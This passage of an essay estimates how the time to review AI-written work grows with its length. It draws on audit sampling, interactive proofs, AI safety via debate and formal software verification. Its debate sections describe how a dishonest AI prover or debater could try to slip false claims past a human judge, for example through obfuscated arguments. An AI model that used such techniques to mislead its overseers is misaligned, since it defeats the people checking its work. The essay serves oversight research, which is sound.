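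Bańka and Chudziak tested the model on FEVEROUS, a set of claims labeled by whether text and tables support them. They built artificial documents of 10, 20, 40 and 80 claims, 1,000 of each type for every setting, and ran 20 random checks on each. The results for five checks per document were as follows.

| False claims in an unreliable document | Measure | 10 claims | 80 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
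| 2 | Share of unreliable documents that pass | 22.0% | 88.0% |
| 2 | PVP | 0.820 | 0.532 |
| 5 | Share of unreliable documents that pass | 0.3% | 72.0% |
| 5 | PVP | 0.997 | 0.581 |
| 20% of all claims | PVP | 0.819 | 0.761 |

With two false claims among 80, a pass barely improves on the reader's starting odds of 50%. More checks help but don't stop the decline. With five false claims among 80, raising the number of checks from 3 to 10 lifted the PVP only from 0.550 to 0.667. When the number of false claims grew in proportion to the document, as in the last row, five checks kept most of their value at every length, which matches the auditors' result. FEVER, a similar set of claims that relies on text alone, gave nearly identical figures for two false claims.

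These experiments confirm the arithmetic but add little to it. The simulated reviewer took the right answer for every claim from the labels, and the program drew claims at random, so the results had to agree closely with the formula, which gives 87.8% where the simulation gave 88.0%. The study used no AI-written documents or human reviewers. Bańka and Chudziak describe it as a controlled test of limited checking and acknowledge that in practice claims may differ in importance, errors may be correlated and reviewers may make mistakes.

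Their most optimistic assumption may be that p stays at 0.5 for every length, since a longer document has more chances to contain an error. Suppose each claim is false with probability 2%, independently of the others. Checking some claims then reveals nothing about the rest, and the chance that the whole document is correct depends only on how many claims the reviewer leaves unchecked. To keep that chance at 80% or more, the reviewer can leave at most 11 unchecked, whatever the length. The reviewer must therefore check 9 claims in a document of 20 and 69 in a document of 80, which gives an apparent exponent of about 1.5 over that range. For much longer documents the exponent falls back towards 1, because the reviewer is checking nearly everything.

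A reviewer who recognises only 80% of the faults in a sample needs to check 74 items instead of 59 to rule out a 5% error rate with 95% confidence, and still 74 if the population grows tenfold. But if the work contains only one error, that reviewer has just an 80% chance of finding it even after reading everything, so no sample size gives 95% confidence. The PCAOB treats failure to recognise errors as a risk separate from sample size, one that remains even when an auditor examines every item.

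Checkers do make mistakes. In Pennsylvania's 2024 audit, officials counted 55 batches of ballots from 32 counties and found seven discrepancies. According to the Pennsylvania Department of State's *November 5, 2024, Risk-Limiting Audit Report*, such discrepancies typically come from errors in the hand count or from unclear marks on ballots.

### Choosing which items to check

The pessimistic calculations so far give every item the same chance of selection. The main reply to them is that reviewers usually know something about where errors are likely or would do the most harm, and should use that knowledge. The PCAOB tells auditors to examine individually any item for which the risk of sampling is not justified, such as one large enough to cause a serious misstatement by itself. Auditors can also sort the remaining items into groups of similar items and sample each group, which may reduce the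 total sample.

*Characteristics of Audit Sampling* (2017), a chapter of the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants' guide, gives an example of $2 million in new fixed assets. Five purchases account for $1.6 million, and 400 small ones for the other $400,000. An auditor who examines the five large purchases in full covers 80% of the money, and can then decide whether to sample the other 400.

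*Monetary-unit sampling* builds this preference into the random selection. The auditor picks individual dollars instead of purchases and examines whichever purchase contains each chosen dollar. In the same example, an auditor who tolerates a misstatement of $100,000, or 5% of the total, would need to pick about 60 dollars, one in every $33,333. If the five large purchases are each worth more than $33,333, the sample is certain to include all five and will include about 12 of the small ones, so the auditor examines about 17 of the 405 purchases.

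The sample size still depends on whether the tolerable misstatement grows with the company or stays fixed. If the company grows tenfold, a sample of 60 dollars is still enough when the tolerable misstatement also grows tenfold, but the auditor needs 600 when investors still can't accept a misstatement above $100,000. The method also requires a measure of importance before the review starts. An accountant can read the price of an asset off the ledger, but the reviewer of a research report may have to understand the argument before knowing which claim the conclusion depends on.

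Selecting by risk has a similar limit. Suppose an agent marks 10% of its claims as doubtful, and these contain 80% of its errors. If a document of 1,000 claims contains one error, checking the 100 marked claims gives an 80% chance of finding it. To reach 95%, the reviewer must also check 675 of the 900 unmarked claims, for a total of 775, compared with 950 if no claims were marked. Review time still grows in proportion to length unless the marks cover almost every error.

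When a computer program does the work, one test of each kind of automated step may be enough, according to the same guide, if the auditor has also confirmed that the controls over changes to the program are effective. This is because an unchanged program treats every transaction alike. The same reasoning helps a reviewer when an agent has written a script that processes 100,000 rows. It doesn't apply when the agent has read and judged each row individually, since it might handle row 70,000 differently from row 7.

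Researchers have also used sampling to save labour when evaluating AI-written text. *LongEval* (Krishna and colleagues, 2023), which gives guidelines for judging whether summaries of long documents are faithful to their sources, reports that scores from judging half of a summary's small units correlated highly with scores from judging all of them. Bańka and Chudziak describe later methods that break long text into claims and estimate how many the evidence supports, and say that checking every claim remains costly.

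A score is an average, so the reviewer needs to check a fixed number of units rather than a fixed share such as half, which would give an exponent of 1. If 90% of the clauses in a long text are faithful, a random sample of about 140 estimates that figure to within 5 percentage points, whether the text contains 5,000 clauses or 50,000. That is good enough for comparing two AI systems, but not for someone who is about to publish the text and needs to know whether a particular clause is wrong.

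Better selection also doesn't help find items missing from the list being sampled. The PCAOB points out that an auditor who samples recorded purchases will never discover an unrecorded one, and has to sample from another source, such as later payments. Similarly, a reviewer who samples the claims in an AI-written report won't notice that it omits an important study. Sampling also reveals little about errors that arise from the links between steps. If two claims out of 1,000 contradict each other but each looks fine alone, the reviewer has to check both to see the problem. A random sample of 59 includes both about once in 290 attempts, and a 95% chance of including both takes about 975 checks.

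## The case for slower growth by proof: checking a long computation without repeating it

A random sample of 59 items will almost certainly miss a single error among 10,000. But for some kinds of work, computer scientists know checks that catch a single error almost every time and take far less effort than redoing the work. Several AI safety researchers have built on these checks to argue that people could oversee AI work that is far too long for them to read. If they are right, the exponent for such work is close to zero.

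### Freivalds' check of a matrix product

Suppose an agent has multiplied two matrices, A and B, each a table of numbers with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, and returned a table C as the product. The schoolbook method takes 1,000 multiplications for each of the million entries, or a billion in all. In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a much faster way to check the answer. The reviewer draws a random column t of 1,000 zeros and ones, multiplies B by t, multiplies A by the result, and multiplies C by t. If C is the true product, A(Bt) and Ct are identical.

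As a small example of a wrong C, let A have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the agent returned (19, 22) and (43, 51).

| Column t | A(Bt) | Ct | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | passes |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | passes |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | fails |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | fails |

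Half of the possible columns expose the error, and *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* proves that at least half always do. If C is wrong, AB − C has a non-zero entry somewhere, say in column k. With the other digits of t fixed, switching the k-th digit from 0 to 1 changes an entry of (AB − C)t by a non-zero amount, so that entry can't be zero for both values.

A wrong table therefore has less than one chance in a million of passing a check with twenty fresh random columns, even if only one of its entries is wrong. Each column requires multiplying a table by a column three times, at a million multiplications each time, so twenty columns take about 60 million (counting multiplications by 0 and 1), or 6% of the schoolbook method's billion. For tables of 10,000 rows and columns the share is 0.6%, because the schoolbook work grows with the cube of the table's width and the checking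 work only with its square. The checking work therefore grows as the 2/3 power of the schoolbook work.

The saving is small for small tables. For tables with 20 rows and columns, checking with five random columns takes 11,700 additions and multiplications, while computing the full product takes 15,600. The agent must hand over C before the reviewer draws t, because an agent that knew the column (1, 0) was coming could have returned the wrong table above and passed.

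### Interactive proofs and the sum-check protocol

Freivalds' check needs only the agent's answer. In an *interactive proof*, the checker, called the *verifier*, can also ask questions, which it chooses at random. The verifier has little computing power, and it does not trust the powerful *prover* that answers. An honest prover must be able to convince the verifier of a true claim, and the verifier must reject a false claim with high probability whatever the prover answers.

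Many of these proofs rely on the *sum-check protocol*, which Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan devised around 1990. The prover states the sum of a polynomial g over every way of setting its variables to 0 or 1. For example, if g(x, y) = 3xy + 2x + y and arithmetic is modulo 101 (keeping only the remainder after division by 101), the four values are 0, 1, 2 and 6, so the sum is 9.

The verifier asks for the polynomial in x that remains after summing over y, instead of adding up the four values. The correct answer is s(x) = 7x + 1. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 1 + 8 = 9, draws a random number from 0 to 100, say 5, and computes s(5) = 36. The claim about four values is now a claim about two, that g(5, 0) + g(5, 1) = 36. The next round removes y in the same way, and the verifier then computes g once, at a random point.

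Suppose the prover had claimed that the sum was 10. To pass the first test, it would have to send a different line, such as 8x + 1, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 10. Two different lines meet in at most one point, so for at least 100 of the 101 possible draws, the prover would have another false claim to prove. With the draw of 5, it would have to show that the value is 41 when the true value is 36.

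If the polynomial being summed has v variables and degree at most d in each, and the arithmetic is done modulo a prime p, a false claim passes with probability at most v·d/p. A sum over 30 variables has more than a billion terms, and the prover has to work through all of them. The verifier checks 30 short polynomials and evaluates the original polynomial once, so its work grows with the logarithm of the number of terms.

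In 1990 Adi Shamir extended this method to prove that IP = PSPACE, meaning that a problem has an interactive proof with a polynomial-time verifier if and only if an algorithm can solve it using a polynomial amount of memory, or space. "Polynomial" means growing no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. An algorithm with that much memory may still need exponential time, so the verifier can check computations that it may not have time to run.

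### How encoding makes one error easy to find

Encoding the work can spread out a single error, so that a random check will probably hit it. For example, a list of 1,000 numbers can be encoded by finding the polynomial of degree at most 999 that passes through them, using arithmetic modulo the prime 1,000,003, and writing down its value at all 1,000,003 points. The encoded list is about a thousand times as long. Two different polynomials of this degree agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one number in the original list changes more than 99.9% of the encoded one. Someone who compares the two encoded lists at one random position will notice the change more than 99.9% of the time, compared with 0.1% for the original lists.

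Babai, Fortnow, Levin and Szegedy applied this idea to whole computations in *Checking Computations in Polylogarithmic Time* (1991). They proved that for any ε above 0, a computer can rewrite a formal proof of length N, in time about N^(1+ε), so that a randomised checker can verify it in time (log N)^O(1/ε), where O(1/ε) means at most some constant times 1/ε. The statement being proved must also arrive in an error-correcting code, because a checker this fast doesn't read all of it and would overlook a small change. If checking time grew with the square of log N, a proof of a billion steps would take 2.25 times as long to check as one of a million, so between those two lengths checking time would grow roughly as N^0.12.

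The *PCP theorem* (for "probabilistically checkable proofs"), which Arora, Safra and others proved in the early 1990s, reduces the reading further. It covers every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Each true statement has a proof of polynomial length that a verifier can check by reading only a fixed number of its bits, using a number of random bits proportional to log n, where n is the length of the statement. The verifier always accepts a correct proof and rejects any supposed proof of a false statement at least half the time. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that reading three bits can be enough for a non-trivial check.

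In 2008, Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum studied *delegated computation*, in which a weak computer (the verifier) gives a job to a strong, untrusted one (the prover). Their theorem applies to circuits, or networks of simple logic gates, whose wiring follows a regular rule. A circuit's depth, d, is the length of its longest chain of gates in which each needs the output of the one before. For a circuit with S gates, the prover's time is polynomial in S. The verifier's time is nearly proportional to the length of the input when the circuit is shallow, and otherwise grows with d and the logarithm of S. A matrix product is shallow because its multiplications don't depend on each other. If every step needs the previous one, d is as large as the number of steps and the verifier saves no time.

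A long chain of steps is easier to check if little information passes along it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a later result by Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum, in which the verifier's time grows with the square of the memory the computation uses, but only with powers of the logarithm of its running time. For example, computing a bank balance over a million transactions takes a million steps, but each step needs only one number from the step before.

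| Result | What the verifier reads or computes | What the prover pays | Chance that a false claim passes one run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum-check | v short polynomials and one value of g | work on all 2^v terms | at most v·d/p |
| IP = PSPACE | a polynomial number of messages | up to exponential time | at most 1/3 |
| Babai and colleagues | a few places in the encoded statement and proof | time N^(1+ε) to rewrite a proof of length N | a fixed constant below 1 |
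| PCP theorem | the statement and a fixed number of bits of the proof | polynomial time to rewrite the proof | at most 1/2 |
| Delegated computation | the input and a number of messages that grows with depth | time polynomial in the circuit's size | at most 1/2 |

Repetition lowers all of these probabilities. Twenty independent runs turn a chance of 1/2 into one in a million.

### The human share of a formal check

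The verifier in these theorems is a computer program, so little about human hours follows directly from them. If an agent's script has added up 100,000 rows, a trusted computer can add them up again with almost no human time. Checking a proof instead saves machine time, which matters when rerunning the work would take too much computing or when nobody trusts the machine that ran it.

A successful check doesn't show that the formal statement matches the original claim, as *Human-LLM Deliberation* acknowledges, so a person still has to confirm that it expresses what they wanted. This takes constant time for a statement like "C is the product of A and B", which is one line for tables of any size. But for a payroll program that must follow 400 rules, somebody has to compare 400 formal rules with the employment contracts. If the number of rules grows in proportion to the task, so does human review,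 although checking a rule may be much faster than checking the code that implements it. Writing the machine-checkable proof adds more human work unless the agent does it.

### Debate between two AI systems

Much professional work requires judgments that only a person can make, such as whether a clause is ambiguous or a study has a serious flaw. Theorists model these judgments as an *oracle*, a black box that answers questions, and count the questions that the verifier asks it. This count is the closest equivalent of human review time in their theorems.

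The classical results no longer hold after this change. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that IP = PSPACE and the PCP theorem are false for computations that consult an arbitrary oracle. The sum-check example suggests why. The verifier there needed the value of g at x = 5, although the original sum used only 0 and 1. A person can say whether clause 12 of a contract is ambiguous, but can't supply values at extra points that don't correspond to any clause.

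Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed adding a second AI system that argues against the first. They proved that for any problem in PSPACE, there is a polynomial-time judge for which optimal play, in a debate with polynomially many steps, gives the right answer.

In one of their examples, Alice states how many primes there are below a billion, and Bob disputes her total. Alice must then state the number in the lower half of the range, which fixes the number in the upper half. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob picks a half with a wrong count, which is then split the same way. After 30 halvings a single number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. The judge does some simple arithmetic and one test, while a direct count would take a billion tests.

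Irving and colleagues' proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. They say this has to be tested empirically in each setting, and they describe the complexity results only as analogies. In their experiment, the judge was an image classifier. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two agents chose which six pixels of a handwritten digit it saw. That supports the idea that a judge can decide well from very little evidence, but the agents could not lie about the pixels' values.

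The 2018 theorem assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power. In *doubly-efficient debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues require the honest debater to win with a reasonable amount of computation, even against an opponent with unlimited power. One debater, Alice, writes out every step of the work, the other, Bob, points to one step as wrong, and the judge looks only at that step. For work of T steps, the honest debaters' effort grows as T·log T, while the number of human judgments stays constant. In their motivating example, a human rater would see a fixed number of sentences from a contract, however long it is.

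A later paper, *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), counts the bits that the judge must read. If a circuit of s gates computes the answer, log₂ s + 3 bits are enough: log₂ s for Bob's pointer to a faulty gate, and one each for the value Alice gave for that gate and its two inputs. That is about 23 bits for a million gates and 33 for a billion. When the answer depends on all n bits of the input, the judge must read at least log₂ n bits, so logarithmic growth is unavoidable. The count excludes the length of Alice's transcript, which has a billion entries for the billion-gate circuit.

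### When people disagree, and when nobody can find the flaw

People can answer the same question differently, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also treat each judgment as a probability. In their example, an AI system reviews studies of caffeine and learning and must leave out any with a clear methodological flaw. Alice excludes one and estimates that three quarters of raters would agree with her. If Bob objects, human raters judge that study, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to her estimate.

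The number of judgments in this version grows with K², where K measures how far the final answer can shift when the probability behind every judgment shifts slightly. K² may not depend on the length of the task, but it is multiplied by a large constant. With K = 1, the published protocol requires the raters' share to lie within 1/600 of Alice's estimate and specifies a sample of 192·150²·ln 100, or about 20 million judgments. Theorists rarely try to make such constants small, and the computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones. But even an ordinary survey calculation gives roughly 350,000 answers for a margin of 1/600 with 95% confidence. The number of judgments can therefore stay constant as tasks get longer and still be too large to collect in practice.

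K can also grow with the length of the work. If a contract is acceptable only when each of its 1,000 passages is, a tiny shift in opinion about every passage can produce a large shift in the verdict, and K is about 1,000. Asking several people about each passage and taking the majority answer would lower K if most people agree on each one. In a debate, the extra ratings add mainly to the debaters' work, because the debaters predict what raters would say and the judge consults real raters only about the disputed passage.

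A more basic difficulty is that Bob may know an argument is wrong without knowing where. Suppose x is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method finds its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime, divides the possible factors into ranges and says none contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one range does, but Bob can't say which. Researchers call this the *obfuscated arguments problem*. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) reports that it arose in earlier experiments with debate. Doubly-efficient debate avoids it by requiring Alice to write out an argument so complete that a person could judge every step.

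*Prover-estimator debate* drops that requirement. Alice splits her claim into subclaims, and Bob gives each a probability of being true. Alice must then pick a subclaim whose probability she thinks is too high or too low. The debate continues on that subclaim, and a human judges only the final round. If neither of them can find the flaw, Bob can assign a little doubt to every subclaim, and Alice gains almost nothing by attacking any of them.

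Their theorem requires the correct argument to be *ρ-stable*, meaning that if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of changing, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρ·ε. For example, the claim that most studies support a drug has ρ = 4 when two thirds of them do, and an argument that needs all five of its subclaims has ρ = 5. With d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can secure an average payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), which is 1/4,096 for ρ = 4 and five levels. A dishonest Alice averages at most 1/ρ^(d+1) times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small error term. To ensure this, Bob needs computing effort that grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each level, so q has to stay small. These figures come from a July 2026 version, which corrects an error in the earlier preprint's main theorem.

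In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) return to a single prover and assume it has limited computing power. They show that if the final answer stays the same when up to a share ε of the judgments are wrong, a verifier can check the work using a number of human judgments proportional to 1/ε. The sample needed for an audit shrinks in the same way when the tolerable error rate rises. The paper also cites a proof that no single-prover method can work for every computation that consults an oracle. If the answer depends on every judgment being right, the verifier has to check them all, and human effort grows in proportion to the work.

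### Random checks by one person

*Human-LLM Deliberation* covers the more familiar case of one person who questions one AI system and sometimes makes mistakes. Its main example is a ten-session conference schedule that must meet 100 requirements, such as a given speaker not being in two places at once. The organiser draws requirements at random and checks them against the records.

If only one of the 100 requirements fails, each random check has a 1% chance of picking it. An organiser who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time needs 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule down to 5%. If only a fifth of the questions are random and the rest follow the conversation, the organiser needs 1,663. Going through all 100 requirements once would be quicker. Because a schedule is not encoded, the number of random checks needed grows in proportion to the number of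 requirements, as it does when looking for a few false citations in a legal brief.

Each round of Freivalds' check has a 50% chance of finding any error, so only a few rounds are needed, but on a fixed budget even a few can be too many. In the paper's example, a person divides 120 units of effort equally among several random columns, aiming for at most a 5% chance of accepting a wrong product and at least a 90% chance of accepting a right one. Five columns meet both targets. Four give too little protection against a wrong product. With six or more, the guaranteed chance of accepting a right product falls below 90%, partly because each extra check is another chance to make a mistake.

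One exact multiplication with the same budget has a 6.2% risk, which misses the 5% target. But this comparison depends on assumed figures for mental load. If the multiplication's load is half the assumed figure, its risk falls to 3.4% and it meets the target.

### Which conditions ordinary work meets

Exact methods such as sum-check need a formal specification of the task. Such a specification exists for reconciling two ledgers by fixed rules, for many data conversions and for some parts of software. There usually isn't one for a market analysis, a legal brief or a design proposal, because the client can recognise good work without being able to define it.

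The encoded input is a smaller obstacle, because a computer can encode any file without using a reviewer's time. But the code protects only what is in the file. If an agent worked from an outdated price list, a proof that it processed the list correctly will still pass.

AI agents are well suited to doing the prover's extra work, since their time costs little compared with a reviewer's. In doubly-efficient debate, that work grows as T·log T, where T is the number of steps in the original computation. For a million steps, log₂ T is about 20, so the prover could need about twenty times the original effort. Writing out every step is harder when the work rests on an expert's sense of what is plausible. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say a key limitation is that the debaters must produce reasoning that people could have judged step by step, given enough time.

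Reliable and consistent judgments are probably the hardest condition to meet. Chen and colleagues suggest rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. If each of five people is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, the majority is right 94% of the time. This multiplies review time by a constant factor, so the exponent doesn't change. But a summary that misleads one reviewer may mislead all five, and then the vote doesn't improve accuracy.

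### From the number of judgments to hours

Even where the conditions hold, a constant number of judgments doesn't imply constant review time. The 2018 and 2023 debate papers are mainly about training, and the human judgments they count are labels that teach AI systems to argue well. Once a system is in use, people can rely on its answers without judging a debate each time. Similarly, the guarantee against a dishonest prover in prover-estimator debate is an average over many questions, so it doesn't assure a client that the particular 160-hour project they have just received is reliable.

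The theorems also assume that the size of each question doesn't depend on the length of the task. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues that fits this assumption, a long argument about a code change narrows down to which version of a library the company is running. A judge could settle that in minutes without reading the code. But if the disputed step is a design choice that makes sense only in light of forty earlier ones, the judge must understand those first. If that background grows in proportion to the project, so does the time for a single judgment, and the exponent is back at 1.

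*Human-LLM Deliberation* describes experiments by Saunders and colleagues (2020) in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but their verdicts on individual steps varied widely and the combined verdict was unreliable. The paper also cites studies in which judges were more accurate with two opposing AI debaters than with a single AI adviser that had to argue for the wrong answer half the time.

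The paper's own simulations had no human participants. One language model defended an answer and a weaker one questioned it, but no check had a known chance of exposing an error. Among answers that the defender never changed, the weaker model accepted 15% of the wrong ones and 67% of the right ones on a set of difficult science questions. When the same two models were tested on a harder exam, the weaker one accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones.

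## The case for faster growth: when the reviewer must re-derive the work

Sampling and formal proof save time by letting a reviewer settle a question from a small part of the work. People who expect review time to grow faster than the task doubt that a small part is enough for a research paper, a design proposal or a large piece of software. They think the reviewer has to re-derive the result, and that each step takes longer to judge in a larger piece of work.

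If the time to check one step grows as the task length to the power δ, total review time grows as the task length to the power 1 + δ. When the exponent for total review time is 1.5, a step in a 160-hour project takes 6.3 times as long to check as a step in a 4-hour task, or about 19 minutes instead of three.

### Reasoning that the work leaves out

The writer of a research paper has a network of claims, evidence and assumptions in mind. Ma (2026) argues in *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation and Verification* that prose puts this network into a single reading order and loses part of it. Writers leave out assumptions that would be tedious to list, and they mark the connections between claims only with transitional phrases.

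A reviewer has to work backwards from the text to the reasoning behind it. The central claims may be worded slightly differently in the abstract, the results and the conclusion. The reviewer has to identify them, find the evidence for each, guess the missing assumptions and test whether the evidence supports the claim, which often means recomputing or rereading. When an AI system wrote the text, the reviewer may be looking for reasoning that was never done.

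According to *A Visionary Look at Vibe Researching*, the time this reconstruction takes grows with the depth of inference as well as the length of the work, because a reviewer who skips a level of reasoning can miss errors that compound. If review time is proportional to length times depth, its exponent is 1 plus the exponent at which depth grows with length. A list of separate data corrections has a depth of one however long it gets, so its exponent is 1. An exponent of 1.5 would require work 100 times as long to have chains of inference ten times as deep. Neither Ma nor *A Visionary Look* estimates how depth grows in real work.

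Reviewers of human work can often avoid re-deriving it, because they can trust the author or ask questions. In a survey on reviewing pull requests, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 52.6% of respondents said they trust the author's reasoning when a person wrote non-trivial logic, while only 15.0% said they trust AI-written logic if it passes its tests. The share who ask for clarification was 70.9% for human-written code and 50.0% for AI-written code. The two questions about trust differ in wording, and respondents reported using different kinds of checks on AI-written code, but not more kinds. The answers are also not linked to the size of the change. Having no author to ask could lengthen every review by the same factor, which would raise the coefficient b without changing the exponent.

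Ma thinks arguments take so much effort to check because they are written as prose, not because checking is inherently laborious. Ma proposes a "blueprint", a graph in which the author records each claim, its evidence and its assumptions, so that a reviewer can check short local arguments one at a time. Building one takes expert judgment about how to divide the argument. If agents could build blueprints reliably, the reviewer would have less to reconstruct, though someone would still have to check that the graph matches the work.

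### Rereading and rechecking

A reviewer can hold a short memo in mind, but halfway through a 300-page report, they may find a figure that seems to conflict with an earlier one and have to go back. Ma gives the example of a limitation that an author acknowledges in one place and ignores in another. Neither passage looks wrong alone, so the reviewer notices the problem only by remembering the first passage or rereading it.

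Errors found late can also undo earlier approvals. If a reviewer discovers at hour 90 of a project that the agent misread a unit of measurement at hour 5, the reviewer has to recheck every step that used the measurement, including steps already accepted.

Suppose that inspection takes 6 minutes per hour of task length, that the reviewer finds an error on average once every 10 task-hours, and that each error forces a recheck of a fifth of everything accepted so far. The expected review time in minutes is then

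6·L + 0.06·L²

A 10-hour task takes 66 minutes to review, 6 more than without rechecking. A 100-hour task takes 1,200 minutes, twice as long as without rechecking. The local elasticity is 1.09 at 10 hours and 1.5 at 100, and it approaches 2 for very long tasks. This faster growth depends on assuming that each error affects a constant share of the earlier work. If the reviewer instead has to recheck two hours' worth of work per error, however long the project is, review time is 7.2 minutes per task-hour and the elasticity stays at 1.

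There is some evidence from software that a small change can force a lot of rechecking. Engineers have proved, with a computer's help, that the code of the seL4 operating-system kernel meets its specification. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2017) report in *Provably Trustworthy Systems* that during the original project, one change to less than 5% of the code led them to rework 17% of the proof. Other changes had much smaller effects.

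### Errors that are harder to find

A METR researcher argued in January 2026 that doubling the length of the tasks an AI system can do does not double the degree of automation, partly because better agents will probably fail in more complex ways. If a better agent needs half as many interventions but each takes 50% more labour, total labour falls by only a quarter. If each takes twice as much labour, nothing is saved. *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), which covers AI-assisted research, adds that more capable models may produce more interconnected material and take researchers into fields they know less well.

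One reason to expect subtler errors is that agents learn to avoid the obvious ones first. Suppose an older agent's work contains eight errors that take 5 minutes each to find on average and two that take 60, while a newer agent makes only the two hard ones. If each error follows Lijo's search curve, a reviewer needs about 83 minutes to find 95% of the older agent's errors but 180 minutes to find 95% of the newer agent's, even though the newer agent's work is better.

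However, 83 minutes of review leaves half an error on average in either agent's work, so a reviewer who cares about how many errors remain would spend the same time on both. Subtler errors increase review time for a reviewer who insists on detecting 95% of the errors in each agent's work.

If agents' errors became subtler over several years, comparisons across those years would overestimate the exponent. People give longer tasks to newer agents, so reviews of long tasks would take longer for a reason unrelated to their length. Subtler errors would not make review time grow faster with length for any one agent.

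### Claims about growth that nobody measured

People who review code often say that large changes take disproportionately long. The contributor guide for Chromium, the open-source project behind Google's Chrome browser, includes the line "Review time often increases exponentially with patch size" (a patch is a proposed code change). Kudrjavets and Rastogi (2023) quote it in *Does Code Review Speed Matter for Practitioners?* and call it an anecdotal assessment.

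The line can't be literally true over a wide range of sizes. If 100 lines took ten minutes to review and the time doubled with every further 100 lines, 1,000 lines would take 85 hours. The writers probably meant that review time grows much faster than in proportion to the number of lines. They may also have been including time spent waiting. Kudrjavets and Rastogi explain that some researchers use "review time" for the whole period from publishing a patch to accepting it.

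Reviewers also disagree about what counts as a large change. Kudrjavets and Rastogi quote a developer from another survey who could not review more than 50 changed lines well. In their own survey of 75 developers, the median answer for the largest acceptable review was 800 lines.

Two theoretical papers from 2026 assume faster-than-proportional growth. The "Superlinear Verification Cost" lemma in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* assumes that the links between claims multiply faster than the claims, which need not happen if each claim has only a few links. *NOVA* assumes the exponent for checking cost.

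*NOVA* also derives a cost of D^α, with α above 1, for obtaining D distinct discoveries. With α = 1.5, ten times as many discoveries would cost about 32 times as much. This is the cost of generating candidates, which rises because an AI system keeps repeating discoveries it has already made. It is unrelated to how long a person takes to check a piece of work.

### Proofs that grow with the square of the statement

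The best quantitative analogue comes from engineers who prove software correct by writing proofs in a formal language, with a program called Isabelle checking every step. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, analysed 15,018 lemmas (proved statements that later proofs can use), with about 215,000 lines of proof. The lemmas came from four parts of the seL4 verification and two other large projects in the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library.

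Klein and colleagues report that within each of six projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size. The quadratic curve explained between 69% and 94% of the variation (R² of 0.69 to 0.94). Statement size is the number of distinct definitions a statement depends on, including definitions used inside other definitions. Proof size is the total number of lines needed to establish the statement, including the proofs of all the lemmas it relies on.

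The people who wrote the proofs also recorded their effort, and Klein and colleagues found that working time grew in proportion to proof size, with an R² of 0.91 across the parts of the project. Since proof size grew with the square of specification size, this suggests that the effort of proving software correct does too. Klein and colleagues caution that the two analyses did not measure exactly the same thing.

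The post *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025) gives an intuitive explanation of why proof effort grows with the square of a system's size. To prove that code never breaks a rule, an engineer has to consider all the data that could affect the code and all the other code that could change those data. Both grow with the system, and the effort depends on their product. In an idealised calculation, splitting the system into ten independent modules would cut the effort to a tenth. The post argues that seL4 can't benefit much from this because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

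There are good reasons not to read this result as an exponent of 2:

- **The curve is not a pure square.** Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. For a project that models a dialect of Java, their fitted curve for a statement of x definitions is 0.12x² + 16.48x + 283 lines. Its local elasticity is 0.41 at 10 definitions, 1.29 at 100 and 1.73 at 400. Below about 49 definitions, proofs grow more slowly than statements.
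- **The measure of statement size uses hindsight.** The fit is much weaker in most cases unless one ignores definitions that the proof never had to look inside. For the Java project, R² was 0.35 before this adjustment and 0.71 after it. Klein and colleagues argue that an engineer could make roughly the same adjustment in advance.
- **Other proofs don't follow the pattern.** When Blanchette and colleagues analysed the whole archive of 215 articles, about half either had an R² below 0.5 or had too few lemmas to fit a curve. About 50 had an R² above 0.7, mainly those on software verification.
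- **The lemmas overlap.** A line in a widely used lemma counts towards every later lemma that relies on it, so the 15,018 data points are far from independent.

Comparisons between whole systems are no clearer. According to the 2025 post, seL4 has a specification of 4,900 lines and a handwritten proof of 165,000 lines, while SeKVM, another verified system, has a specification of 1,700 lines and a proof of 24,000. Based on these two alone, proof length would grow as specification length raised to a power of about 1.8. But a third system, CertiKOS, has a shorter specification than SeKVM and a proof about four times as long. The post advises against reading much into so few systems.

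Writing a proof also differs from reviewing one. The author has to discover why a statement is true, but the reviewer mainly has to read the statement, because Isabelle checks the proof. How the study applies to review time therefore depends on what an agent delivers.

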